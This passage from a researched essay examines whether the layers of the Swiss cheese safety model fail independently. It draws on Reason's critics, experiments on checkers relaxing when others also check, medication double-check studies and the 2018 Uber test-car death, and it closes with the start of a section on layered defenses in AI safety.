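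Both are cases of behavioral coupling, since people skipped a check in the belief that someone else was doing it. Leplat also cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas of shared activity, though these areas were only a small part of the total. That fits Leveson's argument, but shared work may also be harder or more dangerous in other ways.

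STAMP can help analysts find such relationships before an accident, but it does not produce a miss rate. Leveson doubted that probabilities could capture bad management or complex human decisions, and she thought that anyone who knew enough to measure a design flaw should fix it instead. That is good advice for a misleading indicator light, but a hospital choosing between one checker and two still needs to estimate their miss rates.

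### Reason's other drawings

Larouzee and Le Coze replied to the critics in 2020. They wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the criticisms concerned only the simplified drawing that Reason published in 2000 and neglected his other versions. His 1993 diagram, for example, has a separate path by which managers' decisions weaken the defenses without any error by front-line staff. Reason added this path after studying accident reports, including those on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In 2008, according to *A Critique of Pure Reason*, he added a mouse gnawing at the cheese.

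Larouzee and Le Coze also found that Leveson had misread the model. She wrote that it treats a worker's unsafe act as the final event, but the arrow through the slices ends in an accident. Hopkins found that Leveson was wrong to accuse Reason of failing to recognize that the foundation for an accident may be laid years earlier, since a latent condition is such a foundation.

Still, Larouzee and Le Coze overstate how narrow the criticism was, since Leveson's evidence on independence came from the text of Reason's 1990 book. They also answer a different objection from the one about coupling. Several of Reason's drawings have something like a line from management to multiple defenses, which represents a shared cause. Showing behavioral coupling would require a line from one defense to another. The closest is his 1995 diagram with double-headed arrows, which he soon abandoned. The neglected drawings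 therefore show that Reason considered common causes, but they give little sign that he thought of barriers as responding to one another.

Larouzee and Le Coze also considered the critics' motives. Researchers make their names by challenging established authors, and consultants can profit by replacing a popular product. Reason had similar incentives, having presented his ideas at more than 280 conferences and worked part-time for Wreathall's consulting company until 2012. These motives may explain the tone of the debate, but they don't affect whether barriers are independent.

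### Hopkins on necessary causes

Hopkins wrote his 2023 essay for a volume in Reason's honor. He mainly argued that Leveson confused two meanings of "cause." A sufficient cause brings about the result by itself, as the first domino does. A necessary cause is one without which the result would not have happened. Hopkins wrote that in Reason's model, each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident and none is sufficient. If the first barrier fails, the model assumes that the second "will normally not fail."

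This is a good answer to the comparison with dominoes. Hopkins noted that even Heinrich did not think accidents worked that way. Heinrich conceded that a person with faults may never act unsafely, and that someone who falls may not get hurt.

The charge that the model assumes independent barriers is harder to answer in this way. Hopkins granted in a footnote that barriers "are often not fully independent of each other" and that the failure of one sometimes causes the rest to fail, citing Macondo as an example. He added that "this is not the fault of the model."

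His distinction between causes cannot show that a second barrier will normally hold. Suppose a medication error gets past two checkers and harms a patient. Either checker could have prevented the harm, so both failures were necessary causes. That is true whether the second checker misses 10% or 90% of the errors that get past the first. Only evidence about the second barrier's conditional miss rate, such as Transocean's study of blowout preventers in real emergencies, can show whether it normally holds.

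Moving from causes to recommendations raises a further difficulty. Hopkins argued that investigators who find necessary causes can propose changes that make similar accidents less likely. But when investigators conclude that a better second check would have saved a patient, they assume that everything else that day would have stayed the same, including how carefully the first checker worked. If the hospital then improves the second check, the first checker may hear about it and check less carefully.

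Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, independently, and new equipment cuts the second checker's miss rate to 5%. The share of errors that both miss should fall from 1% to 0.5%. But if the first checker relaxes and starts missing 20%, that share stays at 1%. The hospital would have fixed a real cause that the investigators identified, but just as many errors would get past both checkers.

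### Wrong or only incomplete

Whether the model is wrong to leave out dependence between barriers depends on how people use it. An investigator can list the defenses that failed without knowing how they affect one another, so for that purpose the model is incomplete but not misleading. Anyone calculating the chance of an accident needs conditional miss rates, meaning how often each barrier misses a hazard that earlier barriers also missed. The model does not contain these rates, and using ordinary miss rates instead is a mistake by the person doing the calculation rather than a flaw in the model.

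In that strict sense, Hopkins is right and Leveson's word "assumed" is too strong. Reason had argued that a poor safety culture could open holes in every slice, so he could not have thought the slices were independent.

Hoffman and Wilkinson, in *The barrier-based system for major accident prevention*, showed that the Swiss cheese model can be extended to cover how barriers change over time without discarding its slices. After the Macondo blowout and a similar one off Australia, they built a diagram that sorts a company's barriers into those that work, those that are broken without anyone knowing, and those the company knows are broken. Barriers move between these groups as they fail, staff discover the failures, and the company repairs them. The company can also invest in new barriers, but Hoffman and Wilkinson argued that each addition can make the safety system more complex and harder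 to manage. Beyond some threshold, more barriers can make accidents more likely, so there may be an optimal number. They called their conclusions preliminary because an important investigation of Macondo had not yet finished.

The analysis uses Reason's barriers throughout, which supports the view that his model is incomplete rather than wrong. But the threshold comes from what the analysis adds to the model and cannot be derived from the barriers alone.

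Blaming users for their mistakes is a weaker defense of a teaching aid than of a theory. Reason and his co-authors defended the model in 2006 as a means of communication, so it is fair to judge it partly by what people learn from it. If most of them come away thinking that barriers are independent, it is a poor teaching aid, even if Reason never made that claim.

### What health professionals saw in the picture

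*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) provides some evidence on what people learn about the model. Perneger recruited volunteers at a conference on health care quality in Amsterdam and through related websites, and analyzed the answers of the 85 who said they knew the model well. They came from 31 countries, and about three quarters had recently worked in quality management. He showed them the 2000 drawing with its labels hidden and asked them to tick every statement that matched their understanding of it.

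| Statement | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| A slice is a barrier that protects patients from harm | 72% |
| A hole is a weakness in defenses against error | 64% |
| A hole is a latent error | 33% |
| A hole is an unsafe act | 20% |
| Plugging a hole makes health care safer | 89% |
| Adding a slice makes health care safer | 32% |

All six statements are correct by Perneger's reading of the model. Respondents judged an average of 15.3 of the questionnaire's 23 statements correctly, compared with 11.5 expected from guessing. That is a poor result, because 12 of the statements were false, so someone who ticked nothing would have scored 12. People who called themselves very familiar with the model did no better than those who called themselves quite familiar.

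None of the statements covered whether one slice can affect another, so the survey does not show how many readers assume independence. The answers about improving safety give a hint, because more than a third of respondents would probably have chosen to add a slice if the drawing had taught them that every added barrier multiplies safety. But people who prefer to repair slices still face coupling, since a checker may relax after hearing that a colleague's check has improved, just as they might after hearing about a new check.

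In his own summary of the model, however, Perneger wrote that the holes "open and close at random" and that harm follows when they line up by chance. Random movements can still be correlated, but a reader who sees only chance in the drawing has little reason to look for connections between the slices. If a specialist who studied the model could describe it this way, a busy manager might well do the same.

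Perneger suspected that the 2000 drawing had become too simple to be effective, because Reason had removed the causal pathways in his earlier versions. He suggested that the fuller drawings from the mid-1990s might be more realistic. His results are limited because the respondents chose to take part, he had not tested the questionnaire for reliability, and he decided which answers were correct. He left two statements out of the scoring after other experts advised him that they were ambiguous.

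### Hot cheese

In *Hot cheese*, Li and Thimbleby proposed a replacement for Reason's metaphor. They acknowledged that the original was spreading because it was so clear and memorable, and they wanted theirs to be just as easy to remember but less static. In their version, the layers are active and can create hazards as well as stop them.

Leveson's 2004 paper gives the example of an experimental NASA aircraft that flew with two versions of its computerized control system, so that one could protect against errors in the other. Every software problem found in the flight tests came from the extra system that managed the two versions, which was much more complex than the control software itself.

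A layer of this kind can do harm even if nobody becomes less careful. Suppose two independent layers each miss 10% of 1,000 errors, so that 10 get past both. If running the second layer creates 100 new errors that neither layer checks, 110 errors get through, compared with 100 if the first layer had operated alone.

Hot cheese therefore improves on the original by showing how an added layer can backfire by creating new hazards. But it doesn't show how one layer changes in response to another. An overworked nurse might make mistakes while carrying out an extra check and still be as careful as ever about the original one. To represent a nurse who becomes less careful about the original check because there is an extra one, the drawing would need a slice whose holes grow when another slice is added.

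## Experiments on whether people check less when others also check

Accident reports cannot show how often people check less because of another safeguard without causing harm, but experiments can. Researchers have some people check alone and others share the task with a partner, then compare how much checking each person does and how many errors each misses.

Psychologists call a drop in effort on shared work social loafing. In the classic examples, people clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope when others do it with them. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when a partner is good at the task, and when one person's work duplicates another's. A routine double check can meet all of these conditions. But people can also try harder when working with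 others, either to outdo a partner or to make up for a weak one, so theory alone does not settle how a second checker will affect the first.

### Two people watching the same machine

Dietlind Cymek, a psychologist at the Technical University of Berlin, has done much of this research. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, almost all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They had to order chemicals, change coolant and monitor an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. The system gave 144 diagnoses, and participants could verify each one by opening two readings.

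The researchers randomly assigned some people to work alone. They told the rest that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system, and that only the team's result would count. A partition kept the partners from seeing each other's work.

People working alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while those with a partner checked 85. The gap grew during the session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and those with partners checked slightly less. Pairs together checked an average of 125 diagnoses, counting each one that at least one partner had checked, but the difference from 112 was small enough to be due to chance.

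The two-checker calculation applies to these results if a skipped check counts as a miss. A person working alone missed 22% of the diagnoses. If two people had each kept that miss rate and skipped checks independently, both would have missed the same diagnosis 4.9% of the time. Instead, each partner missed 41% and the pair missed 13%, so the second person delivered about half of the expected improvement. The break-even miss rate, at which a second person adds no improvement, was about 47%, not far above the partners' 41%.

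Because the automation never made a mistake in this experiment, the results show how often people skipped checks, but not whether they missed failures as a result. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) therefore included failures for participants to find. People who shared the monitoring again made fewer checks, and they found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even the partners' combined results were no better than those of one person working alone.

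A 25% drop in each person's detection rate cancels the benefit of adding a second person only if a lone monitor finds at least about 89% of failures. Someone who finds 60% alone would find 45% with a partner, and the two together would find about 70% if their misses were independent. With less capable monitors, something else must explain why pairs did no better than individuals, such as partners overlooking the same failures, or the experiments may have been too small to detect a modest gain.

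Cymek also tested a remedy, in which some of the people with partners expected feedback on their individual performance after the experiment. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than a single person. They also knew about their partners, so knowing that someone else is checking does not by itself make people check less. In these experiments, people checked less when they expected only the team's result to count.

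Two earlier aviation studies found that crews of two caught no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers did not measure how much each person checked, so they could only guess that loafing was the reason.

### Inspecting what someone has already inspected

In factories and hospitals, a second person often checks work after the first has checked it, and may see what the first decided. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, studied this arrangement with people checking documents for errors. Cymek reports that the second person spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but did not slacken when the first was less reliable.

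Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first inspector with an industrial robot arm. They analyzed results from 42 students who had searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred except for a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where they looked and for how long. About half the students worked alone. The others saw red marks on the defects that the robot had supposedly found. The robot only appeared to inspect the boards, and the researchers had placed the marks themselves. They marked every defect in the first 240 images but left five of the 24 defects in the last 80 unmarked, as if the robot had missed them.

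Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same share of each board, so those measures alone would not have revealed the gap in detection. Both groups also said they had worked hard and felt responsible for the result. Cymek and colleagues suggested that the students working after the robot had looked at the defects without really taking them in.

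The result is suggestive but not strong. Students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with a robot and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give nearly 0.06. The lone workers also had to find every defect themselves for the first three quarters of the session, so they may have had more practice.

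Even if the effect is real, the students still added a lot of protection. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, or 5.2%. If a student then missed 34% of those, about 1.8% of all defects would go undetected, compared with 0.8% if the student were as attentive as the lone workers. The lone workers missed about 20% of all defects. The robot could not relax in response to the student, so the experiment could not test the worst case, in which both checkers slacken. The researchers thought people might also slacken when checking after software with no robot body, which would include people who review AI output.

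In the 2024 study, a further test with human partners, Cymek had participants search 320 grainy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the similar letter F. Only one image in ten contained an E because radiologists and baggage screeners also look for rare targets, which people tend to miss. The frame around the images changed color when a participant took too long.

In the first of two experiments, with 60 people in the analysis, partners knew about each other but did not see each other's results, and neither partner slackened. Lone inspectors found an average of 3.6 of the nine targets in each quarter of the session, first inspectors found 4.5 and second inspectors found 4.1, and these differences could be due to chance. Pairs found 6.4 of the nine, or 71%, compared with about 64% expected from two lone inspectors whose misses were independent.

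In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks they believed their partners had made. In fact, a script had marked every target in the first three quarters of the session and none in the last. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone. The difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant, though it may be partly because first inspectors took extra care, knowing that someone would see their marks. Second inspectors did not differ reliably from people working alone. In the last quarter, second inspectors found 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, lone inspectors found 3.2, and pairs found 6.1.

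The extra detections came with more false alarms. In the second experiment, pairs raised an average of 4.3, compared with 1.6 for a lone inspector, although the second inspectors raised very few.

These results only partly replicate earlier ones. In experiments that Cymek and Manzey published in 2022, people checked the quality of chemicals while also doing two other tasks. Second inspectors checked much less than people working alone if they could see a reliable partner's verdicts, and about as much if they could not. Cymek suggested that the 2024 participants may have reduced their checking less because they had only one task. That is plausible, but one study listed in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* found that independent checkers detected 95% of errors regardless of their workload or time on shift.

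The 2024 design may also have hidden some drop in checking. When the marks disappeared in the last quarter, the second inspectors began to search slightly more of each image, which suggests they had noticed a change. A colleague who only occasionally misses a target would not alert them in this way.

Hospitals that have two radiologists read each mammogram must also decide whether to show the second reader the first reader's findings. Cymek cites a Dutch study in which detection was marginally better, and false alarms slightly more common, when second readers had not seen those findings.

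### Independent and primed checks of medicines

Hospitals distinguish independent double checks from primed ones. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the order, calculates the dose and examines the drug without hearing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse reveals part of the answer, such as by holding up a syringe and asking, "Is this 5 milligrams of morphine?" The second nurse may then look for confirmation and overlook signs of an error.

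"Independent" here describes the procedure and does not guarantee that the nurses' errors are statistically independent, since both nurses may misread the same label and each knows that the other is checking. Priming is also a form of behavioral coupling, because the first nurse's answer changes how the second one checks, even if the second tries just as hard.

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues found that nurses hardly ever performed independent checks, even where the rules required them. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared what the nurses gave with the patients' charts.

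Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and included a flow chart explaining how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses (1%), a primed check for 3,296, and an incomplete check or none for the remaining 231.

The mandatory checks made no detectable difference. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. These rates are high because the researchers counted departures from hospital policy or the manufacturer's instructions, and many of the errors could have caused little or no harm. However, the group without a complete check was small, and after adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the researchers could not rule out anything from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase.

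For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a second check, and they did so for 416. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without, and the adjusted odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check. Only seven of these optional checks were independent, so independence cannot explain why they seemed to work better than the mandatory ones.

A nurse who asks for a check because something seems wrong may get more careful attention than one who asks because a rule requires it. But the optional checks may also have been less effective than they appeared. Nurses chose them more often when they were not multitasking, and although the researchers adjusted for this, the nurses who chose them may have been more careful in ways the observers could not record.

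Neither comparison shows how much less carefully the nurses checked when a colleague also checked, because the researchers did not know how well each nurse checked alone. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which adds up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital for mandatory checks alone. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses do not follow the rules for double checks.

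Before the Sydney study, Koyama and colleagues reviewed the quantitative research up to October 2018 in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019). They found 13 studies. Only three were of good quality, and only three reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that double checks reduce errors.

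Some individual studies found fewer errors with double-checking. Observers recorded 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses had double-checked. In a 1992 trial that covered 46 weeks and more than 129,000 doses, two geriatric wards switched between one nurse and two, while a third always used two. The wards recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 3.0 with one. But the trial relied partly on voluntary reports, which miss many errors, and error rates fell in all three wards during the trial, perhaps because the staff knew about the study.

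In one of the good-quality studies, a simulation, a second checker appeared to help a great deal. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues, 2018) assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to treat a simulated patient with a drug that required either a single or a double check. The simulation included two planted errors, a wrong vial and a wrong dose. Every double check caught the wrong vial. Single checks caught the wrong dose 9% of the time, and double checks caught it 33% of the time.

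Two independent checks that each caught 9% of errors would together have caught only about 17%, so the pairs did better on both errors than multiplying the miss rates would predict. But the dose result is based on two successes with a single check and seven with a double check. The single-check drug was midazolam, a sedative, and the double-check drug was insulin, which nurses may treat with more care regardless of the rules. Koyama and colleagues also report that nurses found both planted errors more often in independent double checks than in primed ones, and that some junior nurses deferred to senior colleagues.

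A larger trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, published in March 2026, tested independent checks directly and also measured loafing. Working in 41 pairs, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked sets of medicines with planted errors. Each pair did both single checks and independent double checks, in random order, so differences in skill between two groups could not explain the result. Single checks caught 66% of the errors and double checks 78%, but double checks took about five minutes longer for each set.

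Only experienced nurses benefited from double checks, catching 63% of errors with single checks and 83% with double checks. Nurses with less than five years of experience caught 73% with single checks and 67% with double checks, a difference that could be due to chance. They also showed the clearest loafing, with a detection rate 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

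A rough calculation suggests how the second check could have added so little for early-career nurses. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught about 58% as first checkers. For the double check to reach 67%, the second nurse must have caught only about a fifth of the errors the first had missed. The first nurse would then have checked less carefully than when working alone. The second may have done the same, or the remaining errors may have been harder to see.

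### How much protection the second checker added

The table compares the share of errors that one person missed, the share that two such people would miss if their misses were independent, and the share that pairs actually missed. For the 2016 monitoring experiment, a miss is a skipped check.

| Study | One person | Two, if independent | Actual pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cymek and colleagues, monitoring | 22% | 5% | 13% |
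| Cymek, partner's marks hidden | 60% | 36% | 29% |
| Cymek, partner's marks visible | 64% | 41% | 33% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong dose | 91% | 83% | 67% |
| Douglass and colleagues, wrong vial | 46% | 21% | 0% |
| *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* | 34% | 11% | 22% |

The second checker usually helped. In every row of the table, the pair missed less than a person working alone, although in the monitoring experiment the difference could be due to chance. The least favorable results came from the 2018 monitoring experiments, where pairs did no better than individuals, and from the early-career nurses. Neither shows that a pair was reliably worse than one person.

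In the monitoring experiment and the 2026 nursing trial, pairs achieved about half of the improvement that multiplication predicts. The nurses may have checked less carefully because someone else was also checking, but the shortfall could also arise because an error that one nurse finds hard to see is often hard for the next. In the other rows, pairs did better than predicted, but those samples were small, and the rows for Douglass and colleagues compare different drugs.

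People kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own work, when they could not see a partner's answers, or when the partner had proved unreliable. But hiding the answers does not fully solve the problem. The nurses in the 2026 trial were supposed to check separately, and the less experienced ones still did worse as first checkers than they did alone.

The size of the effect in ordinary work is uncertain. Cymek thought loafing might be greater outside the laboratory, where people feel less observed. But people may also have stronger reasons to stay alert at work than in an experiment, since a nurse's mistake, for example, can kill a patient.

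None of these experiments used more than two checkers. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Sagan, who supposed that each added person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. On that assumption, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse. In the 2016 experiment, each person checked 25% less when they had one partner, a steeper drop than Sagan assumed. Adding a third person might cause a smaller drop, since people who have already relaxed have less effort left to withdraw.

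### Risk compensation

People may also respond to protective equipment by taking more risk, which researchers call risk compensation. Rasmussen's example of anti-lock brakes fits this description. A driver who trusts better brakes may drive faster and lose some of the added safety in order to save time, whereas a loafing checker saves effort.

Researchers disagree about how large the effect is. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety features by driving more dangerously, which canceled virtually all of the expected reduction in deaths. But a 2003 study of American seat belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths overall, with no significant sign that belted drivers put other people in more danger. The effect probably also depends on the device, since drivers can notice better brakes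 every day but may never think about a stronger door until they crash.

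## The 2018 Uber test-car death and the removal of overlapping safeguards

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its own driving software in a modified Volvo XC90, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The employee was streaming a television show on her phone.

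Driving software of this kind relies partly on machine learning, and developers expect early versions to make mistakes, so Uber needed other layers to catch them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision and examined these layers in detail. The following table draws on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

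| Layer | What it could do | State on the night of the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's driving software | Detect people and obstacles, then steer or brake | On, with limits on emergency braking |
| Volvo's collision-avoidance system | Warn the driver and brake automatically | Off |
| Operator in the driver's seat | Watch the road and take over | Looking at a phone |
| Second operator in the passenger seat | Record the software's behavior and notice hazards | Absent since fall 2017 |

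### What the software detected

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and moving at 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle," "bicycle" and "other," and each time it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to look out for such people, and operators told investigators they encountered them on test drives.

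The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but suppressed emergency braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator looked up about a second before the collision and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

### Braking limits that relied on the operator

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms, in which the car would brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay applied when avoiding a collision would require the car to brake harder than 7 meters per second squared, about three quarters of its maximum on that road, or to increase its braking faster than the engineers allowed. During that second, the software could check whether the hazard was real, or the operator could take over. After the delay, the software braked if it could still prevent the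 collision within those limits. Otherwise it only slowed the car gradually, because the engineers had not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting document, calls the operator the "primary countermeasure" in these emergencies. Uber's engineers accepted weaker braking because an operator would be watching. This is the same kind of behavioral coupling seen at Macondo, where engineers accepted riskier cement because a test would follow. However, Uber's software did not alert the operator when the delay began, so she had to notice the emergency on her own.

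The concern about false alarms was reasonable. From September 2016 to March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents under computer control, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Needless hard braking makes rear-end crashes more likely, though the NTSB did not say how many of the 25 followed sudden braking.

Removing the delay alone would have helped only modestly. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the software had started braking immediately, within its limits, the car would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. If the braking force had also increased as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

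### Switching off Volvo's brakes

The XC90 came with a system that warned the driver of an imminent collision and braked if the driver did not respond. It could detect pedestrians and cyclists, and it worked whenever a person drove the car. Volvo had made it possible for Uber to have the system switch off automatically when Uber's software took control.

Fortune (2018) reported that Uber disabled the Volvo system to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior." The final report gives two different reasons. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals from the other. The car's brake controls also had no rule for which system took priority if both tried to brake.

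The second problem resembles the one at Überlingen, where a crew received opposite instructions from a controller and from TCAS. Uber and Volvo foresaw that their systems could conflict and avoided this by removing Volvo's system. But Uber's software did not fully replace it. For example, unlike Volvo's system, Uber's would not brake to soften a collision it could not prevent. The NTSB concluded that the decision had taken away a layer of protection and increased the risk of testing on public roads.

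Volvo estimated what its system would have done by simulating 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also moving at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, got similar results on a closed course when it drove the same model at the same speed toward a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

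Volvo's system served as a backup when a person drove the car by hand. When the operator switched to computer control, she gained Uber's software but lost that backup. The NTSB did not compare crash rates in the two modes, so its findings cannot show whether computer control made the car more dangerous overall.

### From two operators to one

Until fall 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, and the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the second person also called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the operations base.

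Uber then installed a tablet on which the driver could record an event with one or two taps, and it stopped using the second operator. The company told investigators that this let it run more test cars. The operator in the Tempe crash began working alone on October 25, 2017, less than five months before the collision. Other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

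The tablet replaced the second operator's note-taking but not their monitoring of the road. It also gave the remaining operator a reason to look away from the road. The NTSB thought a second person could have spotted hazards and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because "everything was going so well." If he was right, managers removed a safeguard against the software's failures partly because the software had a good record, which would be behavioral coupling. The main report gives only the tablet and the wish to run more cars as reasons.

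A second operator might also have made the driver less attentive, since people who shared a monitoring task in some laboratory experiments paid less attention. But someone in the passenger seat would easily notice a driver watching television.

Cutting the crew to one operator probably weakened Uber's supervision too. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, but an operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report her. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed video of this operator before the crash.

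### An operator who stopped watching

During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down toward her phone. She once looked down for 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, which the NTSB thought would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

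The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times under computer control, and Uber's test cars had driven it about 50,000 times in all. The agency cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. It had also found overreliance on automation in two earlier crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

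This effect can cancel an improvement in the software. Suppose the software mishandles one hazard in 100, and an alert operator misses 5% of those. Five hazards in 10,000 then get past both. If engineers make the software ten times better, but operators become so used to its success that they miss half of its failures, five in 10,000 still get through.

Complacency is a plausible explanation for the operator's behavior, but the evidence does not show that her attention declined gradually. She put the phone within reach before the drive, and the show streamed throughout the trip. The NTSB described her long look down as deliberate. Investigators would have needed to compare her early shifts with later ones to find out whether months of reliable automation had reduced her attention, and the report includes no such comparison.

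She was not the only operator to use a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, retraining nine and firing nine. Uber made so few checks that it may have missed others.

A safety manager reviewing Uber's decisions before any test drive could have noted that Volvo's automatic braking was off, that Uber's software would delay emergency braking, and that the passenger seat was empty. The manager would then have seen how much these deliberate changes left to one person's attention. But design documents and staffing plans would not have shown that operators had stopped watching the road. Uber could have discovered that only by checking how they behaved on ordinary shifts, which its cameras already allowed it to do.

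The deliberate changes also made inattention more dangerous. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies that the software could not, and the operator seems to have relied on the software to drive safely without her. This resembles two people checking the same medication, each less careful because the other is there.

### The NTSB's findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, all of which resulted from a poor safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transportation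 department.

Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, called the NTSB's choice of probable cause surprising because the agency had also accepted that people are very poor at monitoring automation. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that Uber could have been expected to foresee complacency, even if the operator could not. These criticisms are persuasive as points about prevention, because if Uber had only replaced the operator, her successor would have faced the same long hours of monitoring, with the same safeguards missing.

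The NTSB made six recommendations:

- It asked the federal road safety agency to require developers to submit safety reports before testing on public roads, and to evaluate those reports, including plans for monitoring operators.
- It asked Arizona to require applications with plans for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review them before granting permits.
- It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
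- It asked Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

None specifically asked developers to test how their safeguards affect one another.

Uber had already restored much of what it had removed. It stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Volvo's system now stayed on, because Uber had changed the frequency of its own radar and worked with Volvo on which system should have priority when both tried to brake. Uber's software no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked even when it could only soften a collision. It also tracked an object's earlier positions and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber reported that, in a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

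Two people again rode in every car, and neither could spend more than four hours per shift in the driver's seat. When the person in that seat looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor.

These changes show that Uber could resolve the conflict between the two braking systems, at least at low speed. Uber said that false alarms had not increased since it removed the braking delay, but it was now testing in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph in Tempe. These tests therefore could not show whether removing the delay would cause more needless braking at the speed the car was travelling when it hit Herzberg.

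## How AI safety work adopted layered defense

Unlike Uber's software, which only had to drive, general-purpose AI models write code, answer medical questions and work on their own for hours, so developers cannot list in advance every way the models might cause harm. Since 2023, researchers, international expert panels and leading developers have recommended several layers of protection, sometimes illustrating them with a drawing of Swiss cheese. They have written much less about whether those layers fail independently.

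### Lessons from nuclear power and cybersecurity

In 2023, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published an early proposal, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues), which recommended defense in depth for the most capable AI models. The paper described the Swiss cheese model as aviation's version of the idea and took three principles from nuclear power: layers should be independent, diverse in design and backed up. Its example of lost independence was the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where a tsunami disabled the external power lines, the emergency generators and several backup batteries. The owner could have waterproofed some of this equipment or moved it to higher ground.

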